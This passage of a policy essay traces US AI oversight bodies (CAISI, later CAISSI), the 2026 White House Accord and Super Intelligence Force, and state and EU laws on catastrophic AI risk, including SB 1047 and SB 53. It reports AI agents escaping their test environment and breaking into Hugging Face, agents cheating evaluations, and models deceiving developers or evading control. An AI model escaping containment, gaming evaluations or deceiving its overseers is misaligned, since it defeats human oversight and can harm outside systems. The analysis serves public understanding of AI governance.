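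VentureBeat reported before Christiano's appointment that some NIST employees objected to it. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about extinction from AI, would compromise the agency's objectivity. Weber would have recognised the conflict, because NIST's authority depends on measurements that anyone can repeat, and its staff were being asked to accept a colleague known to the public partly for a personal forecast. But Christiano was also one of the few people who had organised tests of this kind, so the department could justify hiring him on technical grounds alone.

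### The three mandates

When the Commerce Department announced the institute's creation, it asked the institute to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-made content, and give researchers a place to study emerging risks and known harms.

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) made the institute the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The dangers he listed for it to test included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Models that carry out malicious acts autonomously and models that automate the building of other dangerous models were also on the list, and these were closer to the fears of 2023.

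Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025 (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 3 June 2025). The new centre stayed inside NIST.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Lead federal work on AI safety and trust | Help industry test, harness and secure commercial AI |
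| Dangers to test for | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; models that do harm on their own; models that build other dangerous models | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI | No separate task | Compare rival systems; look for back doors and foreign influence |
| AI-made content | Standards for authenticating it | No task |
| Work abroad | Coordinate with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"; secure American dominance of standards |
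| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, but its mandate barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the agency's information technology laboratory.

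Neither list of tasks contains the word "safety" or mentions loss of control. Lutnick gave a political reason for the 2025 change, saying that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute's standards were voluntary, so they had not legally limited anyone.

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates stronger AI policy, saw more continuity. In the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he welcomed the centre's focus on security flaws and model evaluation, and asked Congress to give it enough resources and authority.

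Carson is right that the testing of weapons and hacking abilities survived, but Carvao's reading better fits the centre's stated priorities. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing whether an American model is dangerous could come under secure deployment but is not a separate priority.

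The word "demonstrable" probably matters more than the missing word "safety". It directs the centre towards dangers that a test can show today and away from those that rest on a forecast, which is reasonable for a measurement agency. But forecast dangers can become demonstrable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, demonstrating a mild form of the autonomous misconduct that Biden had listed but Lutnick left out. The phrase "such as" leaves room for the centre to study this misconduct, and it has done some of this work, including research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

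### Testing by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. By June 2026 the centre had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and renegotiated its earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directives.

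These agreements are the best evidence that the institute became routine in Weber's sense. They outlasted the director, the president and the name under which the institute first signed them, and the number of participating companies grew from two to five. Their weakness is that developers volunteer their models and can stop doing so, a problem the British institute encountered when a company reportedly withheld a model.

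The centre is also no longer the obvious part of the government to do this work. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, is only one of those they must consult. Trump also rescinded Biden's memorandum that month, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

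Under the new framework, the NSA uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A secret benchmark can still give officials a precise rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly.

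### The centre in late 2026

CAISSI still receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent director. In April 2026, a new director lost his job within days. Financial Express's *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, an engineer who runs NIST, has been acting director since.

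The centre has also stopped publishing research, the Associated Press reported on 8 November. Members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It had published at least one assessment after mid-June, of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. NIST has, however, issued guidance under the CAISSI name on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. This is general advice for companies and doesn't give the public information about particular models, as the discontinued evaluations did.

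The centre's chain of command has also become unclear. On 12 October CNA relayed a report from The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

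On 23 November, Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), citing Axios, reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would temporarily run one of those two White House offices, the cyber office. Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead it, and she will advise Clayton until the Senate votes. If the centre's staff do report to that office, their informal superior changed within six weeks of the first news of the plan.

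### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The accord followed both OpenAI's disclosures about its escaped agents and the resignation of an Anthropic employee who had warned publicly about the dangers of AI.

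The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies must also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a danger that the centre's mandate does not name.

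It is still weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments in one important way, because its four layers include no threshold and no duty to stop. They include an outside check, which most company frameworks make optional or limit to part of the work, but each company can choose its own evaluator. The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

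The quoted clauses set no deadlines or penalties. Trump called the pact "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four steps into laws or regulations later.

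A public promise can acquire some legal force because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that do. But the FTC would be punishing a company for misrepresenting its safeguards, so a company with weak safeguards could avoid punishment by describing them honestly.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Clayton leads it, with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Under its charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force is to study risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. It is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security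 breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Its final report must also cover civil liberties and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation.

The charter gives the force 120 days, which would end around the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the government could extend the work or transfer it elsewhere. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department set up its own task force in October, announced it on 5 November, and made it the department's point of contact with Clayton's group. That suggests officials expect the force to matter for some time.

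The Super Intelligence Force cannot give the companies orders. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no statutory authority. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the announcements that would let it enforce the accord. Its leaders have powers in their other jobs, but those powers come from older laws. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the plan lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation.

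Kupor has suggested that the task force may recommend more than self-policing. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said in an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He opposed a broad slowdown because rival countries would carry on. If the task force recommends such audits, the government will need people who can check an auditor's work on a frontier model, and CAISSI is one of the few civilian bodies with experience of this.

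### A feared word becomes an official one

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their communications. The order, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term in any applicable setting.

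Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, the kind of system Yudkowsky expected to kill everyone. In the order, the term covers whatever the law already called artificial intelligence and is meant to express "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warns that this could confuse people, because scientists reserve the word for systems that do not yet exist.

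In Weber's account, followers who turn a prophet's message into routine usually keep the doctrine and soften its demands. The Trump administration took only the most dramatic word from the warning and reversed its meaning. This is not really routinization, because the administration was not trying to carry on the warning. But it shows that a government can adopt a warning's vocabulary without accepting any of its content, which is a reason to judge these bodies by their tasks and powers instead of their names.

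### Does patrimonial administration fit?

Weber used the term patrimonial administration for a form of traditional authority in which a ruler runs the state as an extension of his household. His officials depend on him personally. He picks them for their loyalty, assigns and withdraws their tasks as he likes, and supports them from his own stores or by granting them sources of income. In its pure form, such a staff lacks these features of a bureaucracy: fixed areas of responsibility under impersonal rules, a rational order of superiors and subordinates, regular appointment and promotion, technical training as a normal requirement, and fixed salaries in money.

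CAISSI does poorly on two of the five tests. Its officials formally belong to the Commerce Department but have apparently begun answering to the White House as well, under an arrangement that no public rule describes. Its directors have also left within days or months of starting, in Fall's case without a public explanation. The evidence on fixed responsibilities is mixed. The current list of tasks survived the latest name change almost intact, but it dates only from June 2025, and the president could give other agencies the lead on reviewing new models with a single order. The centre passes the other two tests because its acting director is an engineer and it is publicly funded.

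The Super Intelligence Force comes closer to Weber's description. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that Trump announced it in a social media post and wrote that its leaders would report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and his chief of staff. But it has a written charter and a deadline, and its leaders hold other offices that Congress created.

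A simpler explanation is that American presidents direct the executive branch under the Constitution and have often had the White House handle important subjects directly. Trump's claim to obedience rests on an election and written law, whereas a patrimonial ruler's rests on tradition. The patrimonial label would fit much better if officials had shaped their findings to please him, but there is no public evidence that they have. The label describes how the White House currently manages the centre, not the centre's staff or their work.

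The centre has depended on the president from the start. Biden had it created without a statute and gave it important duties by memorandum, so Trump could rename it and rescind the memorandum just as easily.

### The argument over the White House

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the centre's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. This is plausible, because the NSA, CISA and the Treasury all have roles in reviewing new models, and a small unit deep inside NIST may learn of a decision too late to influence it. Some people also told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British institute moved to the Cabinet Office this year, and its directors' letter helped change a prime minister's policy, which suggests that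 testers can gain from working near the head of government.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings out of deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thinks decisions that matter this much to the public need a public explanation.

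Companies also have reason to worry. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. A developer that gives an unreleased model to an office in the same department has to trust that nobody will use the testers' findings against it in the next dispute. Testers have a harder time giving that assurance the closer they are to the president.

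The halt in publishing partly supports the critics. It came a few months after Lutnick invited the two White House officials to help run the centre, but nobody has shown that they ordered it. The centre had also just lost its director and other staff, which might explain some of the delay. The British government published its institute's warning, but the public has no way of knowing whether CAISSI has given the White House a similar one.

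### What would survive the next election

Trump's renaming order shows on a small scale how a statute limits what a president can change. He could change the centre's name and the wording of its website, but he left the legal definition of artificial intelligence alone and asked his science adviser to draft new language for Congress. A law that named the centre's tasks would protect them in the same way. It could also restore tests for autonomous behaviour and require developers to submit their models, which neither the American nor the British institute can now make them do.

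A statute for the centre would have to come with funding. The centre has the same $10 million as in 2024, but must deal with more companies and test far more capable models. A president who dislikes a statutory body can also leave its tasks in place and deprive it of money, so multi-year funding would protect the centre better than annual funding.

Tenure is harder to secure. Congress could give the director a fixed term, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect the heads of executive agencies from dismissal. Protecting the technical staff may be more realistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre run by an outside organisation. A new secretary could not reassign its scientists, because they would not be civil servants, but the department would still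 control the contract.

The centre could stop publishing evaluations without violating its mandate, because none of its six tasks requires publication. If the law required it to publish each evaluation by a fixed date, with weapons details removed, failing to publish would be a breach that Congress could cite. Carmakers already face a similar arrangement, since the government crash-tests their cars and publishes the results. There are good reasons to let an elected president decide how much risk the country should accept. Under a duty to publish, he could still overrule the testers, but voters and legislators could read the findings he had overruled.

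## Catastrophic AI risk in European and American state law

Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has given its country's AI institute power over developers. Binding rules on catastrophic AI risk come instead from the European Union and three American states. Their core requirement, familiar from the company frameworks, is that a large developer publish its thresholds and safeguards and then follow them. California's legislators openly built on those frameworks. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they found that the major developers had already made such documents an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

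### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's legislators had first passed a stronger bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model commits with little human supervision; or other harms of comparable severity.

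Under the bill, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such harm. No company framework has a rule quite like this. Companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Judges, who have long experience of deciding whether someone acted unreasonably, would not have to accept a developer's own view of how much risk is acceptable.

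Before training began, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. It had to describe in advance when it would do this and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. It was much narrower than the pause that the signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted, since a developer could comply for years without shutting anything down.

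The bill would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have requested the unredacted report. Developers would also have had to write their safety rules objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to readily tell whether they had followed them. This requirement fits Weber's account of legal-rational authority, but much of the discretionary language in company frameworks would probably not have met it.

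Liability drew much of the attention in the debate over California's vetoed AI safety bill. The bill would have allowed the attorney general to hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz answered the message line by line on his Substack, thezvi. He thought the safeguards Newsom described mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. SB 1047 would also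 have banned unreasonably risky releases, so this description understates the bill, but it fits the law that replaced it well.

### What SB 53 kept

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The new law keeps SB 1047's focus on catastrophe, 10²⁶ threshold, published safety document, incident reports, whistleblower protection and plan for a public computing cluster.

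The Act leaves out the shutdown capability, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the yearly audit. It also drops the state Board of Frontier Models and the duty on owners of large computing clusters to check customers who might be training a covered model. A large developer now faces a penalty if it fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it misleads the public. The Act has no penalty for causing a catastrophe, but it doesn't change liability under other laws.

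SB 1047 included a duty of "reasonable care". SB 53 drops that duty and mentions care only in its findings, where the legislators observe that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

SB 53 does not really address the objection in Newsom's veto message. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model is still exempt from them. The legislators conceded that such companies may need regulating later. The change since 2024 was in how much the law required of the companies it covered.

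### Four sets of rules

New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. After Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, they replaced much of the act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats all three states' laws as versions of one template.

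The EU's AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted the code. Yoshua Bengio, the first signatory of the pause letter, chaired one of the groups whose work went into its Safety and Security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

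| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, with the AI Act behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
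| What counts as catastrophic or systemic | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | As in California | As in California | Large effects on the EU market, from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, rights or society; no figure |
| What developers publish or report | Framework; a report with each new model; summaries of internal risk to the state; incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
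| Who audits | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | An independent auditor, yearly | No yearly compliance audit; outside evaluators normally test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

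In all three states, a danger to life shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours. New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts. The requirement is a little like a licence, except that officials cannot refuse a filing on the ground that a model is dangerous. A developer that operates without filing must pay $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

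The Illinois audit is stronger than anything in the other two states. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls and reports any material departure from the rules. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Michael Power's worry about audits applies here too, since the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is any good.

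### Catastrophe as a number

The state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, a number that a bad train crash can reach. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI set higher thresholds for deaths, and the 2023 statement mentioned only extinction. Illinois Senate Democrats quote the sponsor of SB 315, Mary Edly-Allen, on the need for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Legislators have good reason to prefer the lower number, because a state could not enforce a law that applied only after human extinction.

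Besides setting numbers, the definition requires the harm to come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This list follows the warnings of 2023 quite closely, and it treats loss of control more firmly than OpenAI and Cohere do.

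SB 53's definition also has a gap, because it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. So if a criminal directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, the attack seems to fall outside the cyber clause, however many people it hurts. Under SB 1047, a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure could have counted as causing critical harm.

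The states also took a position on marginal risk. They exclude information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other sources are foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks). A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous answers because a rival's model gives them too. Anthropic made the same distinction in 2023, but Google has not.

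The European definition is much wider. It covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which includes some of the concerns that the British government dropped when it renamed its institute. Signatories to the code must assess four risks in every case: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from its framework three months earlier.

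### When a model crosses the threshold

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model above California's computing threshold. Three weeks before the planned release, tests show the model exceeds the company's own threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. Under its published framework, the company will not release such a model until an internal committee finds the safeguards adequate.

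SB 53 requires the company to follow that rule. If it released the model without the committee's finding, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. Under the earlier voluntary system, breaking the same rule carried no penalty set by law.

If the committee approves, the company may go ahead. By the day of release, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. It may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted text for five years. If it instead uses the model only internally, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from that use, normally every three months.

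The company does not have to report the crossing itself as an incident. Under the Act, a "critical safety incident" requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, so a worrying test result does not qualify. An employee who works on these risks may go to the attorney general if he has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the company may not punish him for it.

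The company decides everything else. It chose the threshold, designed the test and appointed the committee, and no official can overrule the committee's view of the safeguards. If the framework had said only that the company "may" delay a release, the company would have no duty to do so.

It could even raise the threshold. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. A company that released the model while the old rule was still on its website might break the ban on misleading statements, but it could avoid most of that risk by publishing the new version first. (No court has to anyone's knowledge settled how far that ban reaches, so this is a reading of the text.)

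The same company would have less freedom under the EU code. Signatories commit to proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary. They make that judgement themselves, but the Commission can evaluate the model and disagree.

### Enforcement so far

Of the three state laws, only California's could have been enforced in 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the law in Illinois, the first state to require audits, takes effect in two stages. California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027, so the public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, if any.

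OpenAI's July incident suggests that the number could be small. Nobody died or was injured in the break-in at Hugging Face, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining clause, on deception, applies only if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could dispute each of these conditions, and OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it owed California no report.

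SB 1047 would have made that conclusion much harder to defend. It defined incidents to include a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and does not require that anyone be hurt. Both are better designed than California's current law to give early warning of the kind of accident that worried people in 2023.

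The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It usually starts with a request for information, though it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. The Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts to do it, and can demand access to the model and, if necessary, its source code.

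The Commission can then ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses can be fined. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before it imposes a fine, so in the first four months it is more likely to request information than to impose penalties. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

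The Commission's power to take a model off the market is the closest any of these laws comes to what advocates of a pause wanted. But it applies only to sales in Europe. The Act does not expressly empower the Commission to halt a training run, and a company could withdraw a model from the European market and continue developing it elsewhere.

### Anthropic's second framework

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and similar laws, and would keep the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary statement of what good practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

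The separation matters legally because California can penalise a company that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has designated the compliance document as that framework. When Anthropic removed its general promise to pause from the scaling policy in February 2026, the rule therefore did not cover that document. If the older policy had been the statutory framework, California could have enforced the promise for the first eight weeks of the year. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, including in the scaling policy.

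Anthropic has separated one set of rules from another, whereas decoupling separates an organization's rules from its practice. The two documents could still be a form of decoupling, with one meant for regulators and the other for the public or the staff. To show that, a critic would need evidence that employees ignore one of them, and there is no public evidence of this.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The statutory definitions are narrower than its own and set a lower threshold, and it needs a document that covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons now that its scaling policy no longer does. But keeping the two documents separate also protects the company. If the state fines developers for breaking their own rules, a prudent lawyer will keep the most ambitious promises out of the enforceable text. The law then covers the modest commitments, while the ambitious ones remain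 voluntary. The line between enforceable and voluntary commitments is less clear at OpenAI, which based its compliance document on the Preparedness Framework.

### Whether the large developers got the rules they wanted

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. New York's RAISE Act gives critics of the AI laws some support for this view. Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act does not include this prohibition, and MultiState notes that it also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared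 in earlier drafts. A legal summary on JD Supra lists the original maximum fines as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended Act lowered them to $1 million and $3 million.

The replacement text came largely from California, where legislators had modeled their law on the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. An idea that a few companies and their advisers developed in 2023 is now law in three states, and the companies still write most of the content.

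Defenders reply that these laws largely spare newcomers and place most obligations on large developers, whereas in Stigler's account established firms often use regulation to keep newcomers out. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model does not need a framework, but it must publish some basic facts about the model, report critical incidents, avoid misleading the public and not retaliate against whistleblowers. New York and Illinois also make large developers pay for administering the law. The industry was not united behind these bills either. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists TechNet, a trade group, among those that opposed the bill unless it was amended.

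This reply works well against the claim that large developers wanted to burden their smaller rivals, but it doesn't address the claim that they wanted to avoid burdens themselves. The changes in New York fit the second claim better. A developer that already had a framework could meet most of California's requirements at little extra cost. Still, lobbying explains only part of the outcome. Newsom had already shown he would veto a stronger bill, and Wiener may have decided a weak law was better than none.

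Illinois is the best evidence against a simple story of regulatory capture, because its legislators added the audit that New York had dropped. In WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), Pritzker blames the lack of a similar federal law on politicians who are "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation.

The companies' strongest advantage is that they decide what their frameworks require. A bill that Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate would limit this advantage by having the state's new AI office set minimum standards for every large developer's framework by July 2028. If the bill passed, an official could for the first time tell a company in one of these states that its threshold was too high.

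## Proposals to slow or ban frontier development, 2025 and 2026

No official in California, New York or Illinois can stop a model because it is dangerous, and the European Commission can only remove one from the European market. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a short Statement on Superintelligence that went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement did not specify who would decide when those conditions were met.

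In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter whose title, "Pacing the Frontier", suggests slowing development rather than stopping it. By the end of November, two members of Congress had drafted legislation to ban frontier development, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed legislation to regulate its speed, adopting the employees' phrase for the rules.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

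Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates its introduction to 3 September 2026, while *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, states that the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September.

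*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrows the first definition to systems that outperform people across most domains.

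The change of wording matters because by late 2026 the best models arguably matched people on a broad range of tasks, so the "match or exceed" version might have outlawed products already on sale. The narrower version probably exempts them for now, but officials would still have to decide what counts as a domain and which people to compare a model with. Yudkowsky's 2023 ceiling on computing power was cruder but far easier to apply.

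Nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could disempower humanity. The bill would also have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system that really was superintelligent could be difficult to destroy.

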